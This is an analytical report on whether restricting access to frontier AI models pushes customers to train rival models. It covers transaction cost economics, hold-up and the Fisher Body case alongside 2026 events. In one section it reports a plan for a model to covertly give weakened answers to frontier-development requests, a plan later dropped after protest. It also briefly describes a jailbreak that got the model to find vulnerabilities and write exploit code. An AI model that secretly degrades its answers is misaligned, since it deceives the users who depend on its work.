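# Whether restricting access to frontier AI models pushes customers to build rival ones

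## What access restrictions are and what the claim says

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them to other firms, which build products on them or use them in their own work. These companies have begun to limit who may use their strongest models and for what, and in 2026 the US government began to do so too. An access restriction is any limit on who may use a model, for what purpose, at what quality or in what quantity.

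Critics argue that restricting access backfires. They say a large customer that cannot count on its supplier will look for a model it controls and may end up training one, which would add another company at the frontier. If they are right, this matters for safety, because one reason Anthropic has given for restricting access is to avoid speeding up other developers whose safeguards may be weaker than its own.

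### How customers use frontier models

Most business customers never have a copy of the model they use. Their software sends each request through an API (application programming interface) to the supplier, which runs the model on its own or rented machines, returns the answer and charges by the amount of text processed. Some customers buy access through a cloud company instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, which saves the customer a separate contract but leaves the developer in control of the model.

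The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, is one example. No supplier can take back a copy that a customer already holds, but the customer needs machines to run it. The best open-weight models also usually trail the best closed ones by some months.

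Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of material, which takes thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its general ability. In post-training, which is much cheaper, developers adapt the model to particular work, for instance with examples of good answers or practice on tasks whose outcome a computer can check. A firm can therefore post-train someone else's open-weight model on its own data and truthfully announce an in-house model without having done any pretraining. A frontier developer trains frontier models itself from pretraining onward, and only such firms count towards the claim that restriction increases the number of frontier developers.

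### Five kinds of restriction

A supplier can cut off a named customer. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the API for Claude, its family of models. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms, and OpenAI answered that such access was standard in the industry for benchmarking and safety work. Suppliers have also cut off the coding tool Windsurf and the AI developer xAI. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool, on 12 November 2026, after SpaceX bought it.

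A provider can also let a customer keep its access but forbid certain uses. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may not use the service to build a competing product or train competing models without Anthropic's approval. Such a clause stops only the customers who respect it or fear being caught. Anthropic began to enforce the ban with software on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.

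Release to selected partners keeps nearly everyone out from the start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had no plans for general release. It gave access for defensive security work to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The launch partners included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so the companies best able to train a rival model were among the few that this restriction gave no reason to build one. By July, according to a CNBC report relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the partner lists of both Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval,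 though the White House called participation voluntary.

A government can also impose a limit that the supplier opposes, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

Rationing for lack of computing capacity involves no judgement about the customer. Every answer uses chips, and when chips run short the supplier must turn away some demand. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht reported that leading developers had repeatedly run short and cut back what they offered. Anthropic's shortage was so severe that it was seeking spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI. Google has rationed Meta's use of its Gemini models. Outsiders find it hard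 to tell rationing from pricing. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it let many subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after 7 July it charged them separately for it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives no reason for the cap.

Anthropic's standard contract gives customers very little protection against access restrictions. Anthropic may end the agreement for convenience with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service. It may suspend a customer if serving that customer would materially raise its costs, and it accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but no contract can stop a government from imposing export controls.

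### Claude Fable 5 and frontier model development

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two have the same trained parameters. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and intervene when they detect a restricted subject. If a request concerned cyberattacks, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

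Anthropic at first chose to have Fable 5 give weakened answers to requests that looked like frontier model development, without telling the user. Its examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines, designing AI chips and setting up the systems that spread training over many machines. The techniques listed in the original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, were altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it worked, and adjusting a small part of its parameters. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

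Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with the two models, gives the stated reason. Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development in general, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it remained uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and enforcing the ban through software would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

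That reasoning goes back to a risk report from February 2026, in which Anthropic listed the ways its work might speed up others: they could distil its models, or learn its methods from leaks or by studying the models, and its commercial success could draw more money and chips into the field. The list did not include help with engineering work, which Anthropic added in June when it pointed to the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development. In the February report, Anthropic also acknowledged that faster progress might reduce some risks, for example by preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. The case for the restriction therefore rested on a judgement that Anthropic itself considered unsettled.

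Protest began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from open-model researchers and from safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who had recently led open-model work at the research institute AI2, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI safety had been a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, thought the restriction was backwards, because a company that wants to slow the frontier should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Others objected only to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep its model out of rivals' frontier work, whether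 for safety, competition or both, and that its mistake was hiding the restriction.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Requests in the Claude apps that trigger the classifier now get an answer from Opus, with a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers can opt to have another model answer instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) pointed out that the restriction itself stayed in force. It also reported a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Fable 5 had degraded its work on inference, the running of finished models. If the complaint was accurate, the restriction affected work some way outside its stated target.

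The dispute over motive matters to customers because a limit based on safety concerns should cover only dangerous uses and those close to them, while one that protects the supplier's competitive position could affect any customer whose business starts to overlap with the supplier's. Customers have no good way to find out in advance which kind they face.

### The export-control directive of 12 June 2026

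Two days after the apology, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a directive under US export-control powers. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running. Fortune (2026) reported the order and the shutdown that night.

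Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that no developer could release a new frontier model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

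The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud resellers. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic reported in June that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding.

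The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, but customers who bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for access to return on those platforms. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff for joint research, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

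The interruption lasted 19 days and the older Claude models covered much of the gap, so the direct harm to most customers was probably modest. More importantly, customers learned that the government could force Anthropic to stop selling without notice. Moving to OpenAI would not have removed the risk, since OpenAI is subject to the same government. The directive is therefore a stronger reason than the Fable 5 classifier for customers to want their own model, especially those outside the United States.

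### The claim as a chain

Put in full, the argument that restriction breeds rivals has four links, and each depends on the one before it:

1. A restriction lowers customers' trust that supply will continue.
2. A customer that has lost this trust prefers its own model to a bought one.
3. The customer's own model reaches the frontier.
4. The number of frontier developers rises.

The loss of trust has the most support. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argued after the June events that Anthropic's abrupt rule changes had made developers doubt whether they should build on any single closed supplier, and that the directive had shown allied governments how fast Washington could cut them off. He compared it to chips and rare earths, where American and Chinese restrictions had each pushed the other side to find alternatives. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and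 new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, which is building models. Spending, such as on second contracts or software that can switch between models, would be better evidence than complaints. If restrictions cause customers to diversify, that spending should follow a restriction and be heaviest among the customers most exposed to it. The events of June 2026 allow such a comparison, because the classifier affected a tiny share of organisations and the directive affected every Fable 5 customer.

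Ng expected businesses and states to invest more in alternatives and gave open source as an example, but a firm that downloads an open-weight model secures its supply without developing a model of its own. Interconnects reported that Anthropic's policy had "galvanized" people who build open models, but those people were already building, so their extra effort does not show that buyers became builders. Evidence of that would be a customer that had been content to buy, began hiring researchers and reserving chips after a restriction, and passed over cheaper remedies such as a second supplier. The timing alone would not be enough, since firms also build in-house models to save money or use their own data.

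The strongest doubts are about whether such a model can reach the frontier. Ng left the question open, noting that frontier training is hard. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, came closest to proposing a new entrant. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warned of a "permissioned frontier" and called for an open research commons with frontier-scale computing. He also put the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and conceded that the commons would not match the largest labs' budgets. Leicht was confident that middle powers, meaning countries outside the leading group, could not solve their access problem by building frontier systems today, and advised them to trade data centres and energy for guaranteed access. His doubt about countries also applies to most companies, but less clearly to the few technology firms that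 can outspend many governments. Evidence that a customer can reach the frontier would be a model that it pretrained itself, that scores close to the leading models on independent tests at the same date, and that keeps pace when the leaders release their next generation.

None of these four writers claimed that the number of frontier developers will rise. Testing whether it does would require counting developers by the same rule before and after the restrictions, subtracting exits and mergers, and estimating how many there would have been without the restrictions. Restrictions could lower the number as well as raise it, because a limit like the one on Fable 5 gives a rival more reason to build its own model but takes away one of the tools it could use to do so.

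One customer completing the chain is enough to add a developer. If, for illustration, each customer independently had a 1% chance of completing it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 39% with 50 customers and about 5% with five. The claim therefore depends heavily on how many customers could pay for frontier pretraining.

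## When firms make an input instead of buying it

The second link in the chain is the claim that a customer that has stopped trusting its supplier will prefer a model of its own. Economists call this general choice the make-or-buy decision and have studied it since the 1930s. When one firm owns two successive stages of production, such as an AI model and the product built on it, they call it vertical integration. In most of their theories, an unreliable supplier does not by itself lead a firm to integrate. The decision depends more on how far the buyer has tied itself to that supplier and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

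### The cost of using a market

Prices could in principle coordinate all production, but Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that much of it takes place inside firms, where managers give orders, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract saves on negotiation, but the further ahead it runs, the less the buyer can say about what it will want. Inside a firm, one contract replaces many because an employee agrees in advance to follow instructions within certain limits. A firm should therefore take on more activities until organising one more inside would cost as much as buying it.

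For decades the idea was hard to test, because an economist could explain any arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost. Oliver Williamson tried to predict which transactions would be costly, first in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975) and then more fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the later book he assumed that people cannot foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps, and that some people will sometimes exploit those gaps. He needed both assumptions because people with perfect foresight would write a complete contract, and people who never took advantage of each other could rely on a general promise to cooperate.

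Williamson then named three features of a transaction that affect how a firm should organise it:

- Asset specificity is the extent to which an investment loses value if its owner uses it for something else or with another partner. The investment can be a machine, a location, staff skills, or capacity that a supplier added for one customer.
- Uncertainty is the likelihood of events that the contract did not provide for. It does most damage when the assets are also specific.
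- Frequency matters because an in-house department has fixed costs, which a firm recovers more easily on large, recurring purchases.

Frequent transactions can also weaken the case for integration. *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics* (2006), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, pointed out that two firms that deal with each other repeatedly have reputations to protect, which may keep them honest without common ownership or even a contract.

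A buyer may start with many bidders, but once the buyer and the winner have invested in assets specific to their relationship, other bidders can no longer compete on equal terms, and the buyer and supplier depend on each other. Williamson called this the fundamental transformation. Without such investments, the supplier must match its rivals' offers to keep the business, however long the relationship lasts.

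Transaction cost economics predicts that firms buy inputs that need only generic assets, and make inputs themselves when specific assets combine with serious disturbances. Long contracts with safeguards suit many of the cases in between. Firms must also weigh the transaction costs they save by integrating against production costs, because an outside supplier can spread its fixed costs over many customers. This counts heavily against in-house frontier models, since a leading developer divides the cost of pretraining among all its customers, while a firm that trains a model only for its own use bears the whole cost.

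Integration can also weaken incentives. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, asked why one large firm could not do everything that several small ones do by leaving its divisions alone and stepping in only when that helped. He argued that the owner cannot credibly promise to leave them alone. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profit away from a division, so the division's managers have less reason to look after the assets or work as hard as independent owners would. A company that buys an AI laboratory should expect some loss of care and effort for the same reason.

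### Hold-up

Hold-up occurs when one party worsens the terms after the other has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press to show how to measure the amount at stake.

The owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it costs $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. Its quasi-rent, meaning what it earns above its running cost and its value elsewhere, is $5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day. The publisher cannot take all of that, because a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands. The first publisher can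 therefore hold up the owner for at most $5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, it could take the full $3,000.

The amount at risk depends on the next-best partner, and a supplier's size or market share does not determine it. The press owner can also hold up the publisher by threatening to withdraw the press when the publisher has no other at hand. Klein and colleagues used this to explain why newspapers usually owned their presses while book publishers did not. A newspaper is worthless a day late, so its publisher needs a nearby press, whereas a book publisher can wait and use a printer anywhere in the country.

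The need for a chatbot or coding tool to answer within seconds exposes an AI customer to hold-up only if its software is not ready to send requests to another supplier. The newspaper also faced time pressure, but distance limited its choice of suppliers, whereas another AI supplier's model is as close as the first one.

Fear of hold-up is costly even if no hold-up occurs, because buyers keep standby facilities and larger stocks and avoid investments that would tie them to one partner. Klein and colleagues expected common ownership to become more likely as the surplus at risk grew. They based this on an assumption they called reasonable, that the cost of contracts rises with the surplus at risk and the cost of ownership does not. They also noted that an employee with rare and specific skills can hold up an employer. This is a concern with frontier models because few people have run a large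 pretraining effort and rival developers are keen to hire them.

### Ownership as control over what the contract leaves out

The hold-up argument does not explain why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as an employee. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, answered this by defining ownership of an asset as the rights to decide everything about it that a contract has not given to someone else, which they called residual rights of control. If a publisher wants an extra print run that its contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

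In their model, two managers first make investments that no contract can specify, such as effort or learning. Later they discover what needs doing and bargain over it. They always reach the efficient decision in the end, but ownership affects how they divide the gain. If they split the gain from agreement equally, the first manager receives

D₁ + ½(S − D₁ − D₂),

where S is the total surplus if they agree and D₁ and D₂ are what each would get if the talks failed. Suppose the first manager can make an investment that costs $70 and raises S by $100. If another firm owns the assets and the investment does nothing for D₁, the manager gets back only $50 and does not invest. If the manager owns the assets and can use them without the other firm, so that the investment raises D₁ by $80, the return is $80 + ½ × $20 = $90, and the investment goes ahead.

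When one firm buys another, the manager who loses control has less incentive to invest in the work. Grossman and Hart concluded that a firm should therefore buy another only if control improves the buyer's own work more than losing control harms the work of the firm it buys. A frontier model's quality depends mostly on the people who train it, which favors leaving control with the laboratory. Customer control makes more sense when the valuable work is the customer's own, such as adapting a model to data that only it has.

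The theory also helps separate the useful part of ownership from the expensive part. Customers mostly worry about decisions that a contract leaves to the supplier, such as when to retire a model version or how strict a safety classifier should be. A customer that has a copy of an open-weight model makes those decisions itself, without owning the developer or pretraining a model.

### Integrating to secure supply

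Hold-up concerns the terms of supply, but a customer may also fear getting no supply at all, which is closer to what happened in June 2026. Coase considered a version of this in 1937, when he wrote that quotas, and price controls that lead to rationing, "necessarily encourage the growth of firms" if they exempt firms that produce for themselves. This is close to the claim that restricting access pushes customers to build rivals, but Coase was writing about how much a firm does internally and did not address whether it could make the input well.

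His condition about exemption also holds only partly for AI. A firm with its own model escapes another supplier's terms of use and rationing, but it remains exposed to a directive like the one of June 2026 unless its model and machines are outside American jurisdiction or the model is too weak to cause concern.

In Dennis Carlton's 1979 theory of supply risk, firms must arrange for an input before they know how much they will need. They make enough to cover the demand they are almost sure to have and buy the rest on the market. An AI customer following this pattern would use a small in-house model for its steady flow of routine requests and buy access for difficult or unexpected ones, so it would have integrated without approaching the frontier.

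In Jerry Green's 1986 model, prices do not adjust, so suppliers ration buyers. The model generally has only two stable outcomes, in which either every firm integrates or none does. If AI markets worked this way, a modest shock could push many customers to start building their own models at the same time. But the result depends on fixed prices, and AI suppliers can raise prices as well as ration access.

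Bolton and Whinston (1993), in *Incomplete Contracts, Vertical Integration, and Supply Assurance*, analysed several buyers competing for a scarce input. When one buyer integrates with a supplier, its own supply becomes more secure, but the other buyers' supply may become less secure because the supplier now favours its partner. This can lead them to integrate too, even without any new restriction on access. Each time a product company and a model developer combine, the developer's other customers have a reason to reconsider relying on it.

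All these models depend on a real risk of shortage, and its expected length matters. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expected the current shortage of AI computing capacity to be temporary. If they are right, a customer that starts a frontier programme to escape the shortage may finish after it has ended. The programme would also need the same scarce chips, so the customer would have to wait for those instead.

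### Tests on car parts and coal

In 1982 Kirk Monteverde and David Teece published a study of 133 components used by General Motors and Ford. They treated the engineering effort a part required as a measure of the specialised know-how its maker would acquire. The carmakers were more likely to make parts themselves when those parts took more engineering effort, as the theory predicts.

A 1984 paper by Gordon Walker and David Weber examined 60 make-or-buy decisions in one division of a large American car manufacturer. Production cost had the strongest influence, and the company tended to buy a part when outside suppliers could make it more cheaply. Competition among suppliers and uncertainty about volume also mattered, but much less. This is probably the more useful of the car studies for AI, because an established AI developer's cost advantage over a newcomer is far larger than any that a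 car-parts maker has.

Paul Joskow's 1987 study covered almost 300 contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. The contracts lasted longer where the two sides depended more on each other, such as where a power station stood next to the mine that fed it. Joskow's evidence on contract length suggests that firms with assets highly specific to one trading partner will often accept a long commitment instead of ownership.

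*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), a survey by Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade, found broad support for the prediction that firms integrate more as assets become more specific and inputs more complex. Williamson counted over 800 tests of transaction cost economics by 2006 and described them as broadly corroborative. He was not a neutral judge, but he relied on reviews by other researchers. Economists have tested Grossman and Hart's theory much less, because a test requires knowing how investments would have paid off under ownership arrangements that nobody adopted.

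These results may apply less well to AI for two reasons. First, firms choose how specific their assets are. Williamson acknowledged that a buyer can redesign a product to depend less on one supplier, with some loss of performance. A customer that fears restricted access may do this, and it would not be counted as a case of integration. Second, the carmakers in these samples were capable of making the parts. The studies show which parts a capable firm prefers to make, but provide almost no evidence on whether a firm without the capability will acquire it.

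### The dispute over Fisher Body

The best-known example of hold-up is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. Klein and colleagues described it in 1978. In 1919 the industry was moving from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which needed expensive stamping machines. General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher, so that Fisher could safely invest. The price was Fisher's cost, excluding interest on capital, plus 17.6%. It could not exceed what Fisher charged other carmakers or the average market price of similar bodies, and disputes went to arbitration.

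Demand then grew much faster than either side had expected. By 1924 more than 65% of the cars General Motors produced had closed bodies. Fisher's capital cost per body fell as it got more bodies out of each machine, but the price formula passed none of the saving on to General Motors. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher also refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926.

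Coase disputed this account in a 2000 article. He stressed that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and that the Fisher brothers had become involved in General Motors' management. He also found that Fisher had built body plants close to General Motors' assembly plants before the merger. Coase concluded that no hold-up had taken place, and that General Motors bought the rest of Fisher to bring the brothers fully into its management.

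Klein did not accept this. He had already returned to the case in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), which presented the hold-up theory as an extension of Coase's 1937 article. In 2000 he argued that the trouble began when demand outgrew the contract. The 1978 paper had reported the 60% stake, but only in a footnote saying that the brothers had clearly kept control.

Coase's evidence on where the plants were makes it hard to use the Fisher Body case as proof that hold-up causes integration, though the broader literature does not depend on that case. Klein's and Coase's accounts also have different implications for AI customers. If Klein is right, a careful ten-year contract failed within about five years because demand changed, and demand for AI is changing faster. If Coase is right, General Motors got the car bodies it needed through a contract and a large shareholding,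 and took full ownership for other reasons.

### What a customer invests in one model

The theory makes the customer's choice depend on how much of its investment would survive a change of supplier. The main items are these:

| What the customer builds | What it can take to another model |
|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | The text, though staff must test it again and usually reword some of it |
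| Tests of answer quality | Nearly everything, if the customer keeps the tests on its own systems |
| Connections to tools and data | The tools themselves; the code that links them to the model needs some changes |
| Fine-tuning on the customer's data | The training examples, but not the tuned model |
| Documents and memory held by the supplier | Whatever the supplier allows the customer to export |
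| Hidden reasoning from a task in progress | Nothing directly; the customer can pass on a summary in plain text |
| Staff know-how | General skill in using models, but less of what staff have learned about one supplier's products |

Good tests remain useful after a customer switches models. They also let the customer check quickly whether a replacement model is good enough, which makes every later switch cheaper. A customer that invests in testing therefore becomes less dependent on its supplier, even if it developed the tests with a single model.

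Narayanan and Kapur considered the cost of switching between models minimal at present. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models that perform similarly, and routing software removes most of the work of moving from one API to another. Suppose a customer pays $10 million a year, a rival offers an equally good model at the same price, and switching would take $400,000 of engineering. The supplier can extract about $400,000 before switching becomes the better choice. If the rival's model were worse, the supplier could also extract the value of the lost quality. Building a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so it makes no sense as protection against losses of this size. The theory predicts that the customer will keep buying, perhaps from two suppliers.

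Switching suppliers is harder for customers who use agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* described how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt the model's hidden reasoning, so that a customer can send it back to the same supplier but cannot read it or give it to another model. The article cited an OpenAI result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it had persistent reasoning and automatic compression of its history, and it produced a sixth as much output.

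Mozilla.ai is building a competing tool, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. Its figures also compare two ways of using one OpenAI model. A customer that moves to Anthropic or Google can use their equivalent features from its next task onward. The loss mainly affects work in progress and customers that want several suppliers' models to cooperate on one task. According to the article, developers also train their models to work with their own surrounding software, so a customer that has built on that software must redesign parts of its system before it can leave.

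Narayanan and Kapur expected switching costs to rise as suppliers look for ways to avoid competing on price alone. A supplier can store a customer's memory, document indexes and workflows, or lock it in with multi-year contracts and prepaid credits. They were most concerned about AI agents sold as digital workers. An agent that has worked with every team in a company holds information that nobody wrote down, and could become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". If this happens, customers will have more surplus exposed to hold-up and more reason to own the model. Suppliers' efforts to keep customers may eventually give those customers a better reason to build their own models than access restrictions do.

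### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Most business agreements hold without anyone going to court, because a firm that cheats loses future business. Klein and colleagues stated that a supplier will keep its word as long as the present value of its future profit from the relationship is greater than what it could gain at once by cheating. A customer can make this more likely by paying somewhat above cost, which gives the supplier future profit to lose.

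Competition between supplier and customer weakens this mechanism. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's payments, but if it also sells a rival product, it may win over the customer's users and gain more than it lost. The customer's switching costs then no longer limit the harm, because the supplier may want the customer's product to fail rather than to get a better price. Economists call this outcome foreclosure.

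A customer's loyalty offers little protection if the supplier expects the relationship to end. Klein and colleagues showed that trust can break down once both sides know which period is the last, because there is no future business to lose. The supplier's reputation can still restrain it if other customers are watching and would leave. That restraint is weaker when they can explain the supplier's behavior by something that does not apply to them, such as a rival developer having bought the customer.

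Model developers are moving towards their customers' markets. Narayanan and Kapur argued that selling access to models will become a low-margin business and that developers are most likely to make lasting profits from products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. They also reported a stronger prediction from Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who criticised the Fable 5 restriction. He predicted that leading developers will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products. A customer that believes this has reason to prepare for worse access even before any supplier restricts it.

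Economic theory supports the second link most strongly when every capable supplier competes with the customer. Switching suppliers then does not solve the problem, so the customer should want a model that none of them controls. Makers of coding tools are the clearest case, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their own coding products. An adapted open-weight model would remove the rivals' control, so the theory does not imply that the customer must pretrain a model or have one at the frontier. The customer would need to go further only if its users would otherwise leave for a product with a stronger model.

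### Contracts that can replace ownership

A customer that depends on a supplier can ask for a contract that limits what the supplier may do. The four most important kinds of terms each address a different risk.

The value of a notice period depends on whether it gives the customer enough time to leave. The 30 days in Anthropic's standard terms may be enough for a customer with good tests and a second supplier ready, but too short for one that has to rebuild an agent system. Thirty days' notice does not help a customer whose alternative is to train a model from scratch. Notice should also cover the retirement of model versions, because a customer can lose the model it relies on even if its account stays open.

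Committed capacity protects against rationing. The supplier reserves a stated volume of computing power, and the customer usually pays for it even if it goes unused. The promise is hard to enforce in a real shortage, when the supplier has the strongest reason to break it. Klein and colleagues gave the example of Westinghouse, which cancelled its uranium supply contracts, claiming "commercial impossibility". Nearly three years later the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the buyers that settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts entitled them to. An agreed payment for each day of missed supply, or a sum held by a third party, would spare the customer some of that delay.

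Price terms prevent a supplier from exploiting a customer that has become dependent, but Fisher Body's contract shows how a price formula can go wrong when costs change. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly, so a customer that fixes its price for several years may pay more than its competitors. A price ceiling, combined with a right to any lower price that similar customers get, would be safer but would still leave quality unspecified. Klein and colleagues expected integration to be more likely where a contract cannot specify every element of quality. Anthropic, for example, originally planned to weaken some Fable 5 answers without telling users, a change that a customer would have struggled to detect, let alone prove.

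A change-of-control clause lets one party end the contract if the other gets a new owner. A recent example is the one in OpenAI's contract with Cursor. Suppliers reasonably want such a clause because a sale could put their technology in a rival's hands. But the clause lowers the price that potential buyers will offer for the customer's company, because they cannot be sure its product will keep working. A customer can try to limit the clause to named competitors, or to secure a transition period long enough to move its users to another model.

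Suppliers usually ask for a larger or longer spending commitment in return for these terms, which makes it more expensive for the customer to leave. General Motors accepted the same exchange in 1919, when it promised to buy its closed car bodies from Fisher so that Fisher would invest. Customers with large budgets can bargain for good terms without giving up a second supplier. Smaller customers usually have to take the standard contract, but they are also the least able to pay for a model of their own.

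## What a customer can do when access is at risk, and what it costs

A customer that cannot get good enough contract terms can prepare a replacement for its supplier's model. The cheapest option is a second API contract, and the most expensive is a research programme to compete at the frontier, which costs billions of dollars a year. Several options in between give the customer its own copy of a model, but only the research programme would make it a new frontier developer.

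### Routing work to another supplier

Routing software sends each request to the model that best fits the customer's priorities, such as cost, speed or which companies may see its data. Most customers adopt it to save money, but it also protects them if one supplier stops serving them, because it can send their requests to other suppliers.

A routing service takes little time to set up. In *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, Mills (2026) reports using one to reach a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in under 30 seconds. A larger service, OpenRouter, offered 400 models in May 2026, and in August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* estimates that changing models takes two lines of code, because most suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format. In practice, the main cost is the time engineers spend testing and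 adapting the product.

The replacement may well be cheaper. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58, on the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best OpenAI and Google models scored 53. The saving can be larger for easier work. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) estimates that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability of the top ones for a sixth of the cost.

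Routing does not help if every supplier refuses the customer, or if a government restricts all of them at once. It may also work poorly when a leading supplier stops selling, because that supplier's customers all turn to the same few rivals, which may not have enough chips to serve them. A customer that has reserved capacity with its second supplier is much safer than one that has only an account there.

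### Running an open-weight model

A customer can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company or run it on its own machines. On 5 October 2026 the price tracker *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies selling access to Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released in July. Prices started at $0.65 per million tokens of input and $9 per million of output. Service varied widely, with one host available only 90% of the time and another taking 58 seconds to begin an answer. A customer would therefore have to test the hosts as well as the model.

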